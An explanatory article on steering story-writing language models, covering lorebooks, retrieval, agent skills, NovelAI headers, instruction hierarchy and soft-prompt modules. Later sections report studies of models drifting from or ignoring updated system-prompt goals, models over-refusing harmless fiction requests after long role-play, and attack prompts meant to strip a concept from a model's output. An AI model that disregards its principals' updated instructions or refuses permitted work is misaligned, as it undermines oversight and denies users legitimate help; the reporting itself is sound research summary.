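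To find out which kind of failure they have, players can check the Context Viewer in NovelAI's *Advanced Settings*. It lists every active entry, the key that triggered it, whether the software included it, and why. If Ned's entry was included and he still hears with his left ear, changing the keys won't help.

### Prose, lists or sample dialogue

Players have argued about how to write entries since at least early 2021. Ned's could take any of these forms:

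- Plain prose: Ned Harrow is Mara's older brother. He keeps bees and is deaf in his left ear.
- Attribute list: [Ned Harrow: Mara's older brother, beekeeper, deaf(left ear)]
- Sample dialogue: "Other side," said Ned, and turned his good ear to her. "Now, what about the bees?"

*/aidg/ World Info Format* (2021), a short guide for AI Dungeon players, recommends writing grammatical, fully punctuated sentences and omitting details such as eye colour and exact height. The guide is partly a joke, but its advice suits a base model. kingbri prefers attribute lists for places and objects, and adds sample dialogue to show how a character feels about them. kingbri also recommends writing lore in the same format as the character description and, where that's impossible, placing the entries that differ further up, away from the conversation.

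There is good evidence that prompt formatting can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took 53 tasks, mostly classification, and changed only details such as capitals, spacing and the separator after a label. With ten formats per task, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst was typically 7.5 percentage points, and at most 76. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones were sensitive too. How well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four instruction-tuned models over 140,000 outputs and found that sensitivity differed sharply between them. This may be why players who used different models reached different conclusions, each correct for the model they used.

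But a classification task has one right answer, and a small change in probabilities can turn it into a wrong one. Such changes matter less in role-play. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 211 characters, each in a structured version with labelled fields and a free-prose version with the same content. They tested five models, with GPT-4o as the judge. In single-turn interviews, the format made no statistically significant difference. In longer scenes with several characters, one model scored 2.5 points higher with structure and another scored 1.5 points higher with prose, on scores of around 30. The other three showed no clear difference.

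The profile's content mattered far more than its format. Scenes in which most of the characters were immoral scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than the rest on every model. Rewriting an entry as a list is therefore unlikely to fix a villain who keeps turning out nice.

Jun and colleagues caution that their result applies to rich profiles, which averaged nearly 600 words. A lorebook entry may be one-tenth as long, and the model may need more help to interpret it. The models they tested were also instruction-tuned. The format could well matter more for NovelAI's older models, which were trained on attribute lists.

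Format also affects how much lore fits. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) generated a world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, in effect a very large lorebook, and rendered it in four formats. Bare lines of attributes used the fewest tokens, while prose, tables and text with headings and bold type used 22% to 37% more. AI Dungeon's 700-token budget fits four entries of 170 tokens, but only three if each grows by 30%. This favours the attribute list, at least without its brackets, over full sentences.

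Eliav also tested recall, and models answered questions about this world almost perfectly until the context reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. After that, accuracy fell and began to depend on the format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats, and no format was best for all models. Many lorebooks are far smaller than 64,000 tokens, so a player with a long context could do without keywords and always include every entry. But the test questions named the thing they asked about, while in a story the model has to recall a detail, such as which of Ned's ears works, without being asked.

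### Matching by meaning

Software can also look for entries with a similar meaning instead of exact words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts about similar things get similar vectors. The software does this once for every entry, then for the latest part of the story, and loads the entries whose vectors are closest to the story's. "Mara's brother came in from the hives" might bring up Ned's entry even though it doesn't contain his name.

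SillyTavern offers matching by similarity as an alternative to keywords. AI Dungeon uses it for its Memory Bank, which *All About the Memory System* compares to automatic story cards. Every six actions, a model summarises a stretch of the story into a new memory. Once the whole story no longer fits in the context, the software ranks the memories by their similarity to the latest action and adds the best matches. When the bank is full, the software discards the memories it has used least.

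Embedding search reduces missed triggers but is harder to predict. SillyTavern warns that nobody can say exactly which entries will load, because that depends on the embedding model, and recommends keywords to players who want consistent results. A bad keyword is also easier to fix. A player who sees that "opened" triggered Ned's card can change the key in seconds, whereas a poor similarity score doesn't show what to change. Because AI Dungeon searches with the latest action alone, a player who types only "wait" gives the search very little to match.

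### Instructions that coding agents load on demand

Programmers now face a similar problem with coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands. A project may have hundreds of rules, but any one task needs only a few. *Cortex* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles this. A file called CLAUDE.md holds the project's general instructions, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, much as AI Dungeon always includes Plot Essentials. More specialised instructions go into skills. The agent sees a short description of each and decides for itself whether to open the full text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that eight of the nine that use skills load them this way.

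A skill resembles a lorebook entry, except that the model decides when a task calls for it, even if no particular word appears. But every skill's description takes up space on every turn, while a lorebook's keys take up none. *@skills* (2026) estimates that agents choose reliably among well under a hundred installed skills, although people have published more than 56,000. A keyword search has no such limit, and a lorebook can hold thousands of entries if few of them match at once. Claude Code can also combine the two methods by showing a skill's description only after the agent has started working with certain files, so that a simple rule narrows the model's choices.

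In several recent tests, agents often left relevant skills unopened. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills for finding flaws in blockchain programs. Depending on the setup, they opened a skill in between none and all of the 40 audits. Only GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex opened skills consistently, and only this setup found many more flaws with skills than without. In *mimeo* (2026), agents opened a profile of an expert's working methods in 5 of 16 runs, but they scored about as well as agents that had the profile in view throughout, so leaving a skill unopened does not always hurt performance.

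*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, also separates finding a relevant skill from deciding whether to load it. It describes a system that loaded a skill in only 31.5% of cases, yet was as accurate (83.8%) as always loading the top keyword search result. By that measure, more than two-thirds of the keyword search's loads were unnecessary.

An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a task needs several. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that opens each of four needed skills with a probability of 60%, independently, opens all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The paper plans 20,400 trials to measure the real rates, with up to 140 other skills competing for the agent's attention, but has no results yet. Keyword matching isn't random unless the player adds randomness. If four names appear in the search range and the budget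 allows, all four entries load.

### From loading to use

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what happens after loading. They collected real cases in which programmers had added a rule to a skill, such as a command to run, and built 80 tasks that needed the new rule. When the whole skill was in the prompt, four agents took the required action 23 percentage points more often with the new version than with the old. When the agents had to open the skill themselves, the gain was 12 points.

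For two of the agents, they followed the rule step by step:

| Step | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the skill | 88% | 89% |
| The part displayed included the rule | 69% | 71% |
| Agent acted on the rule once displayed | 88% | 61% |

Multiplying the rates in each column suggests that an agent read the rule and acted on it in about 53% of runs with Sonnet and 39% with Qwen. Each step has a counterpart in Ned's story. The second step matches his trimming problem, because the test environment showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a file and hid any rules in the middle. The third matches the entry that was ignored. Even with the complete skill in the prompt, Sonnet failed to act on the rule in about a fifth of runs and Qwen in nearly two-fifths, so perfect triggers would not have solved the problem.

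In a separate test with four small open models, a new rule had less effect on a short answer as the context grew. About three-fifths of the effect remained at 15,000 tokens, and two-fifths at 40,000. This is a reason not to keep a whole lorebook in the context at all times just because it fits.

Rules that named a command or file new to the skill raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, while rules about something already mentioned there added only about 8. AI Dungeon similarly advises players to describe what is special about a particular lightsaber, since the model already knows what a lightsaber is. When a request didn't need the new rule, adding it made six models use its command or file name only 2 to 6 points more often. If stories behave similarly, loading Ned's card by mistake would mainly waste space and would seldom add beekeeping to the story. But stories may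 well behave differently, because a coding task gives the model a clear goal and a story often doesn't.

Work on role-play is closer to what players do. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell from the dialogue alone, without a summary of the scene, which part of a character's description was relevant. They report that models often could not. On five small open models, replacing a plain description with a character card changed the average score by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale, while their own method raised it by about 0.2 to 0.4. Their method divides the description into situations, each with cue phrases and matching behaviour, and tells the model to find the situation that fits before replying. This is very similar to a lorebook, except that the model searches for the relevant entry itself.

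These tests treat the character as fixed, as a lorebook does. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) criticises earlier role-play benchmarks for this and introduces one that tests models on a character's next line in long series such as *Friends* and *Star Trek*, where relationships change over the seasons. Like author's notes, lorebook entries go out of date. If Ned sells his hives in the spring, his entry will still list him as a beekeeper. AI Dungeon's Memory Bank may have stored the sale, in which case the model receives both statements, with nothing to indicate which is more recent, until the player edits the entry.

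## Story headers, instruction blocks and system prompts

NovelAI's bracketed style tags work because its training data used them consistently. The company later used instructions in curly braces with the same consistency, as it had used a header at the top of its training stories. Developers train instruction-tuned models to recognise a system prompt, which is also supposed to take priority over other text.

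### NovelAI's story header

A header for Mara's story might read "[ Tags: grief, siblings, beekeeping; Genre: drama ]". The full version has four fields (author, title, tags and genre), so players call it ATTG. NovelAI put headers like this on stories in its training data. Models learn to use them the same way they learn to use the bracketed remarks behind author's notes, except that the company supplied these labels.

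The header belongs on the first line of Memory, at the top of the context. NovelAI warns that it is "heavily associated with a new story" and can cause memory problems if placed anywhere else, presumably because the model treats everything above it as a different story.

The punctuation matters more than the wording. Semicolons separate the fields, and commas separate the items within them. According to *Starting your first story in NovelAI*, an unofficial guide, players can leave out any field but should keep the others in order and list about four genres at most. A short summary can follow, then a line of three asterisks to mark the start of the story. There is no list of permitted tags, and the guide advises players to write whatever they want and try a synonym if a tag doesn't work.

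Erato, a model that NovelAI released in 2024, also accepts a star rating from "[ S: 1 ]" to "[ S: 5 ]". NovelAI describes the rating as a measure of writing quality and says two to four stars seem to work best, while the unofficial guide describes it as a measure of popularity. The label can only reproduce whatever the ratings in the training data measured. *sillytavern novelai*, a guide for people who reach NovelAI's models through SillyTavern, says that NovelAI's own editor adds four stars by default, so some players may be using the rating without knowing it.

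A header describes the story as a whole, so it can't bring Ned into the next scene or make one chapter funnier than the rest. NovelAI calls author and title the least useful fields. A famous author's name may bring in some of that author's style, but *sillytavern novelai* says only that the model will "(maybe)" do this. The unofficial guide's example uses the author name "NovelAI Fan", which the model can't recognise, and the guide says the name will probably affect the writing anyway. That is plausible, but hard for a player to confirm from a few outputs. The guide is much more certain that the model will follow the player's own prose, whatever the header contains.

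### Control codes and labelled training data

Researchers had published a similar method three months before AI Dungeon became famous. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on text with a control code, such as "Horror" or "Reviews", at the start of every training sequence. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a text x. CTRL learned the probability of x given a code c:

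p(x | c) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), c)

The code therefore influences every token, including the first. When the prompt was "A knife" and the code was "Horror", CTRL generated text about a scream and a weeping spider. With "Reviews", it generated a 4.0 rating and a comment that the knife did its job well.

These codes took little work to produce because they came from the source of each text, such as a section of Reddit. General web pages were labelled with their addresses, and users could make up new addresses to suggest a topic, a person or even a date. The named codes, however, were a fixed list of around 50. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared CTRL with another method on seven topics and found matching codes for only five, with none for space or the military. NovelAI's tags are ordinary words, so a player can write "beekeeping" even if no header in the training data contained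 it.

It is less clear how much the training contributes, since a model might understand "Genre: horror" without it. Two later experiments separate the effect of the label from that of training on such labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one. They then gave the model ten tests, each preceded by a suitable web address, such as one for an invented quiz site.

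*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) labelled news articles with their web address, country and continent. It tested models with questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. A model scored only if switching the label between two countries made it prefer the right answer for each.

| Test | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
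| Gao and colleagues: average score, no address | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Gao and colleagues: average score, suitable address | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues: correct switches, country label, 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

A web address had almost no effect on a model that had not trained with addresses. A country label provided most of its benefit without special training, which added less than three points. The difference is probably that the country label gives, in plain words, exactly the information missing from the question, while a web address is only a clue to the kind of text to expect. A genre label is more like a country label, so "Genre: horror" should have some effect on almost any model, and a stronger one on a model trained with headers. GLM-4.6, the instruction-tuned model NovelAI adopted in 2025, doesn't explicitly support the header, but NovelAI says it will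 most likely still understand its general meaning.

The labels closest to NovelAI's tags and genres are those that Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used for topic and format. Unlike web addresses, these did not make training faster, but they were effective for steering. Fan and colleagues also strengthened a label by running the model with and without it and combining the logits:

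z = z_without + γ × (z_with − z_without)

This is the classifier-free guidance that Li and colleagues tried on system prompts. With γ = 1, the header has its normal effect. Suppose the next word must be "read", "smiled" or "cried", with logits of 2, 1 and 0 without a header and 2, 0 and 1 with "Genre: tragedy". The header raises the chance of "cried" from 9% to 24%. With γ = 1.5, the value Fan and colleagues mostly used, guidance multiplies the header's changes to the logits by 1.5, giving 2, −0.5 and 1.5, and the chance of "cried" rises to 36%. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts about health and history for qualities such as coherence and relevance, so their test provides little evidence about whether a header can keep a long story in its genre.

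Developers still train with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, was trained on texts that each followed a readable line giving the text's type, language, domain and source. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes each book in its training data with a title, a highlight and seven tags in order of importance. It also generates a request a user might have typed to get that book, so each book comes with something like a NovelAI header and an instruction.

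### Why a story can outweigh its header

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain with a simple formula why labels in the text lose their hold. Suppose that the training data comes from several sources, and that the model has to infer from the text so far which source f it is continuing:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

A header is evidence about f, and so is every paragraph after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a header makes horror nine times as likely as romance, and that the player then writes paragraphs which are each three times as likely to appear in a romance. After two paragraphs, the two genres are equally likely, because 9 / 3² = 1. After four, romance is nine times as likely as horror. A real model does not calculate the odds this way, but the formula may help explain why the guides tell players to write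 in the style they want and use the header only as support.

### Instructions in curly braces

Clio and Kayra, the two models that NovelAI released in 2023, had an Instruct module for requests that don't fit any field of the story header. The player could type "{ Mara reads the letter and lies to Ned about it. }" in the middle of the story, and the model would write what happened. NovelAI describes this as telling the model what to do, instead of what to continue from.

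The module turns on automatically whenever an instruction appears in roughly the last 1,000 characters of the context. When the module is off, the software leaves any instructions in the story out of the context. At four characters per token, 1,000 characters are about 250 tokens, or one to two turns if each adds 150 tokens. An instruction therefore expires soon after the model has carried it out, which avoids the problem of leaving the announcement of a dragon in the author's note.

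An instruction that takes longer to carry out can also expire before the model finishes. *Author's Note guide* recommends typing short instructions into the story and putting any that need more than three paragraphs in the author's note. The note usually sits three lines from the end, so an instruction there stays in range on every turn. In a long context, an instruction in Memory is too far from the end to switch the module on by itself, because Memory sits at the top.

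Braces also work in lorebook entries. An entry with the key "letter" could contain "{ Ned changes the subject. }", and the software would add this instruction only when the word "letter" appeared in the story. The entry would have to be close enough to the end of the context to switch the module on.

With this method, the text outside the braces is still a story, and the model can take its style from it. SillyTavern can also format the whole context as an exchange between a user and an assistant. SillyTavern's *Instruct Mode* says this formatting has to match what the model was trained on. It says NovelAI's models were not trained on this kind of formatting, so using it for the whole prompt makes their output worse, and it points users to the curly braces instead.

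### Fitting a story into a chat

GLM-4.6 has the opposite problem, because it learned to take part in conversations and the software has to present the story as one. Special markers divide its context into system, user and assistant messages. Broadly, system messages contain standing instructions, user messages contain requests, and assistant messages contain what the model has written. *Changes from Previous Models to GLM* gives roughly this arrangement for a long story:

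1. A system message contains the system prompt.
2. A user message contains Memory, the lorebook entries that are always on, and the instruction "Write."
3. The story follows as the assistant's reply.
4. Further system messages interrupt the reply. One has the keyword-triggered lorebook entries, about 8,000 characters from the end, and another has the author's note, a few lines from the end.

In this format, the model is partway through a very long answer to a one-word request. If the latest stretch of story is longer than 8,000 characters, the software inserts a user message that reads "Continue." about 2,000 characters from the end. The guide doesn't give a reason, but a model trained mostly on much shorter replies might otherwise end the story.

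Players can replace "Write." by opening their story with an instruction in curly braces. The instruction stops applying once it leaves the context, and the guide recommends using the author's note from then on. NovelAI also lets players edit the system prompt and the "prefill", text that the software puts at the start of the latest assistant message. The prefill works like a base-model prompt because the model continues from words that appear to be its own.

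The old memory and author's note boxes now differ in rank as well as position, because memory reaches the model as a user message and the author's note as a higher-ranking system message. If the two conflict over whether Mara has forgiven Ned, the author's note should take priority because of its role, and its position near the end gives it a further advantage.

### Which instruction wins

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, which means carrying out an instruction, from instruction hierarchy, which concerns which instruction prevails when two conflict. Suppose a system prompt says that Mara must never find out who wrote the letter, and the player types that Mara recognises the handwriting. In a plain story, both are just text. Instruction-tuned models are supposed to give priority to the system message, then the user's message, then the output of tools such as web searches.

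Models learn this ranking through dedicated training, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains. The ranking is also coarse, since models learn fewer than five levels and all instructions in the same type of message have equal rank (*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026). If two rules in a player's system prompt conflict, the ranking does not settle which one matters more.

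In practice, models don't follow this ranking reliably. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on conflicts about format, wording and style, which a program can check without a judge. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user's, and others favoured neither. In the Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models.

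The same study found that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user when the user and the system message conflicted, although its internal activations contained information about the conflict, including which one it would follow. Adding a vector to those activations raised the rate at which it followed the system message from 13% to 53%, but the study tested this on only four conflicts.

Some automatic judges make the same mistake as the models. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judge models choosing between two answers tended to prefer one that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of examples where such conflicts were common, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. If a developer trained a model on these judges' preferences to teach it to put the system prompt first, the training could have the opposite effect.

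The system prompt's priority over user messages matters less to a person writing alone than to a company. A company writes a system prompt partly to stop strangers from changing what its product does, but a player of interactive fiction usually writes both the system prompt and the user messages. The player needs the system prompt to take priority over the story so far. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* counts earlier dialogue among the lower-priority inputs, so in principle the system prompt should override it.

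### When the earlier text contradicts the instruction

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something close to this, although with investments instead of stories. A system prompt told a model to manage a fund for maximum profit, while emails from people connected with the fund urged it to reduce emissions. Drift was the share of the budget on the wrong side:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

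Drift is 0.2 when 80% of the budget is in the right stocks and 20% is in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps of trading, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where the models ordered patients in an emergency room. Even so, a system prompt that works well from a clean start may fail once the text contains many examples of the opposite behaviour.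 In a story, a few chapters of a cheerful Mara could have the same effect.

Another of their tests resembles changing the system prompt halfway through a story. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With models like these, a player may have to correct the recent text as well as the instruction.

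A model's obedience to the system message in a direct conflict was a poor predictor of how well it kept to an instruction or switched to a new one. When the system message asked for profit and a user message right after it asked for lower emissions, the two GPT-5 models followed the system message in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, though it drifted easily in other tests. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, though they had switched reliably when the system prompt changed. So training a model to rank messages doesn't necessarily make it keep following an instruction for long.

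Clearer wording helped some models. The original prompt did not state that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held. Adding this made GPT-5-mini follow its goal consistently, but it made little difference to most of the others, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Players can still easily try this, for instance by adding "even when Ned apologises" to a rule that Mara stays angry.

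### How characters fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured how long a character in a system prompt lasts. Seven instruction-tuned models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, for example about a favourite book, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point, so that differences in the answers reflected what had come before.

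The characters became less convincing in knowledge, style and consistency, especially when the user wanted practical help. Even the longest conversations fitted easily into the context window, so the system prompt was still in it. Larger models declined less, but the problem remained at every size tested. A judge model gave most of the scores, and its ratings agreed substantially with those of one researcher who checked 250 of them.

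As the conversations went on, the characters' answers to a personality test moved towards those of the plain assistant, meaning the same models playing no character. A program that looked for word patterns distinguishing the characters from the plain assistant found 41% fewer at the end than at the start. The characters were therefore reverting to the default assistant rather than changing at random. A base model has no assistant voice to return to, so the recent text, which the player can edit, is probably the main thing pulling it away from a character.

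Characters lasted longer in interviews, which is encouraging for storytelling because interviews are closer to role-play. But the interviews also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests, which would be a serious problem for anyone writing horror. Gemma 3 27B, playing Mary Sibley, at first gave vivid advice on how to stage a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused the same request, "even for a fictional TV show".

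From the start, the models also followed other instructions less well when playing a character than when not. The gap narrowed over time, but largely because the models were gradually slipping out of character.

### Keeping the instruction out of the text

Castillo and colleagues built MANCELLE-3B, a model with a separate control channel, to keep later text from overriding an instruction. One part of the model reads a list of features, chosen from 844, that the next passage should or shouldn't have. The part that writes the text can use this information but can't change it. During training, the listed features described the actual next passage, so the model learned to rely on them.

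In a test of the channel, another language model wrote additions to the user's request meant to remove a chosen concept from the reply. MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, while two instruction-tuned models of similar size, steered with ordinary prompts, kept 26% and 19%.

Pythia-2.8B is a fairer comparison. It had a similar amount of training, and the researchers then trained it specifically to express a concept given in its prompt. Without an attack, it expressed the concepts more strongly than MANCELLE-3B, and under this attack it kept 85%. A second attacker, which learned by trial and error, removed 21 of Pythia's 47 concepts but only 2 of MANCELLE-3B's 37. Training a model to obey its prompt gave strong control in normal use, and the separate channel mainly made that control harder to undo.

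Story text isn't written to remove the story's own theme, so these attacks may exaggerate what the channel would add in fiction. The channel also takes only features, or a one-sentence description that software translates into features. It might keep a story sad, but there is no obvious way to use it to express a rule such as "Mara lies only when Ned is in the room." A developer has to build the channel in from the start of training, so players can't add it to an existing model.

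### What writers gain and lose

The main advantage of instruction-tuned models is that players can ask for complicated things directly. For example, "Mara must not open the letter until Ned has left, and if he asks about it, she says it is a bill" contains a ban, a condition and a lie, none of which fits in a header. With a base model, the player would have to write the scene up to the point where the lie was the natural next line. With an instruction-tuned model, the player can type the instruction itself, without knowing which brackets or tags appeared in the training data.

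The drawback is that the model brings its own habits. NovelAI warned that GLM-4.6, which it had not yet trained on stories, might "sometimes behave in undesirable ways". In March 2026 it released Xialong, a version of GLM-4.6 with further training on its storytelling data. According to NovelAI, Xialong adapts better to the player's writing style, gives more varied names and, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs), produces really different results when the player retries. NovelAI gives no figures for these claims, but they indicate which habits it was trying to remove.

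The chat format also changes how the model treats a player's input. In AI Dungeon, "> You open the letter." was a line of the story, and the model continued from it. In NovelAI's Text Adventure mode, Xialong receives the input as an instruction, so the model can also decide how to describe the action. Outside that mode, NovelAI tells players to start actions with a curly brace instead of the old ">" sign, so that the software sends them as instructions rather than as story text.

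## Style modules: learned prefixes

Headers, notes and instructions all require the player to describe the style they want, which is often hard. A player may recognise Shirley Jackson's prose at once without knowing which tags would produce it. With a style module, the player instead supplies several megabytes of fiction as examples, and training turns them into the short sequence of vectors that the software places before the story.

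### Where the vectors go

Before a model's first layer, each token x_i becomes a vector e(x_i), its embedding. In GPT-J, the model behind NovelAI's Sigurd, an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens, so a prompt made of words can use only about 50,000 of the countless possible vectors.

Prompt tuning removes that restriction. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put p free vectors before the text, so that the first layer receives

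s_1, …, s_p, e(x_1), …, e(x_n)

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the vectors s. When the aim is to imitate a body of text, it looks for the vectors that make that text most probable:

maximise Σ_i log p(x_i | s_1, …, s_p, x_1, …, x_(i−1))

The resulting vectors are a soft prompt. Prefix tuning, which *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) had described a few months earlier, puts trained vectors into every layer. Layer l then receives

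s^l_1, …, s^l_p, h^l_1, …, h^l_n

where h^l_i is the model's intermediate vector for token i. In prompt tuning, the model computes for itself what the later layers receive at the first p positions, while prefix tuning sets those values directly. Every written prompt therefore has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but the reverse is not true. In the experiments in *Prefix-Tuning*, training only the embedding layer worked much less well than training all of them.

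NovelAI used the simpler method, prompt tuning. In an October 2022 blog post, it wrote that its text modules were "currently based on prompt tuning". Its *Glossary* says only that modules are "also known as Soft Prompts", which could loosely mean either method.

File sizes also suggest that a module stores one vector per token. A module takes up 20 tokens of context, and *OccultSage's Module Making Guide* (2021) calls it a "200k module". Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up 164 kilobytes, or about 218 kilobytes when encoded as text. Prefix tuning would need two vectors per position (a key and a value) in each of GPT-J's 28 layers, making the file 56 times as large.

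### Making a module

OccultSage had made more than 20 modules by August 2021 and considered the choice of texts the most important step. OccultSage planned a module based on a science fiction trilogy by Thomas Harlan, but dropped it after realising that the model would keep bringing up the trilogy's heroine, Gretchen. The module made instead was for stories about alien archaeology and used ten books by ten authors, totalling 8.5 megabytes.

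The player then cleans the text by removing blank lines, chapter headings, page headers and curly quotation marks, and marks each change of scene with a line of three asterisks. *Dataset Cleaning Guidelines*, by Lion of NovelAI's dataset team, uses asterisks because they were already in the training data for NovelAI's models. It also warns that any forewords and acknowledgements left in the files may turn up in the story.

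Next, the player uploads the files and decides how long to train. According to NovelAI's *Modules At a Glance*, the software cuts the text into pieces of 256 tokens, shuffles them and trains on one piece per step. Google's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* explains that in a step of prompt tuning, the software attaches the vectors to the front of the text, compares the model's predictions with the right answers, and works out how to change the vectors to reduce the error.

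The measure of error, called the loss, is normally the average of −log p over the tokens for a language model, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A player who made a Batman module reported a final loss of 2.64, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.64), or about 7%. NovelAI shows players a live graph of the loss but advises them not to read much into it, since they can't know anything about a module until they use it. Losses for different modules are not comparable, because some books are harder to predict than others.

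Many beginners trained on every piece of their text once, which players called 100% coverage. OccultSage thought this was usually a mistake and recommended different amounts for different purposes:

| Purpose | Amount of text | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A general influence | 5–10 MB | 25–35% |
| The lore of one series | 3–5 MB | 30–50% |
| Playing a character from the books | 3–5 MB | 50–100% |
| Continuing the player's own story | 0.5–1 MB | 100–125% |

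The archaeology module was trained for 3,050 steps, which covered 30% of the text. Because the text was shuffled, nobody could tell which parts the trainer had skipped.

OccultSage saw diminishing returns at about 3,000 steps (768,000 tokens) and attributed this to a module's small capacity. *Tools*, a page of an unofficial guide to NovelAI, gives the same number as a "good soft limit". Twenty vectors contain only 82,000 adjustable numbers, so an early plateau is plausible. But the figure rests on one maker's experience, and others trained for longer. */aids/ Module Repository*, a player's catalogue, includes an *Alien* module trained for 8,000 steps and a C. S. Lewis module trained for 10,000, whose maker was pleased with the result. Neither entry compares its module with one from a shorter run.

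Cost also discouraged long training runs. Each step cost one Anlas, NovelAI's internal currency, and the most expensive subscription included 10,000 Anlas a month. The cheaper subscriptions included 1,000, which did not carry over, so users on those plans had to buy more to train for 3,000 steps.

To test a module, OccultSage generated text from a blank prompt containing only the three asterisks, then from a few one-sentence prompts, and then in an existing scenario with most of its tags removed. If the results were disappointing, the next step was to choose different books.

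### KoboldAI and mkultra

Players who ran their own models had similar tools. *mkultra*, a toolkit by a programmer called corolla-johnson, trains soft prompts of 20 to 100 vectors for the small open models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Its example prompt, trained on William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, has 100 vectors and takes up 401 kilobytes. Researchers later adapted the toolkit for models that generate protein sequences, as AndreaNathansen acknowledges in *protein-prompt-tuning*.

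In the mkultra toolkit, a soft prompt can go anywhere in the context, like ordinary text. A player could put it three lines from the end, like an author's note, although mkultra's makers don't report whether that works better. The toolkit can also train a soft prompt to describe one character or setting, in effect a lorebook entry made of vectors, but its makers call this "highly experimental".

VE-FORBRYDERNE's *mtj-softtuner* made it possible to train soft prompts for larger models, including GPT-J and a 13-billion-parameter Fairseq model, for free on Google's servers. The finished prompts work in KoboldAI or mkultra. Training can start from random numbers, randomly chosen tokens, or a passage the player has written. The *Soft Prompt Guide* (2023), written for KoboldAI users, says the starting passage should make little difference after long training, though it mentions that some players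 found it helpful. *Prefix-Tuning* found that starting from real words worked significantly better than starting from random numbers when there was little training data, so the guide and those players may both be right.

The KoboldAI guide advises collecting at least 8 megabytes of text, whereas NovelAI's dataset team considered 1 to 5 megabytes enough for an author or a theme. KoboldAI's soft prompts could be longer than NovelAI's (the guide mentions 80 tokens), and longer prompts may benefit from more data, though neither source gives measurements.

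### Good at style, bad at facts

The guides agree on what a module can teach. The *Soft Prompt Guide* says that soft prompts are good at changing tone, word choice and formatting but bad at teaching new facts, and SillyTavern repeats this almost word for word. *Dataset Cleaning Guidelines* gives the example of a model trained on descriptions of Pokémon, which will recognise the species' names but randomly mix up their types, moves and appearance. OccultSage puts precise knowledge in the lorebook and uses modules for style and general direction.

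Makers of individual modules reported the same thing. The maker of a module for the science fiction game BattleTech advertised epic battles and political intrigue but warned, "Lore accuracy. Don't hope for it, seriously." Another player trained a module on a web author's stories and had the model explain terms from them. Most explanations were roughly right, but the model wrongly explained some terms that rarely appeared in the stories.

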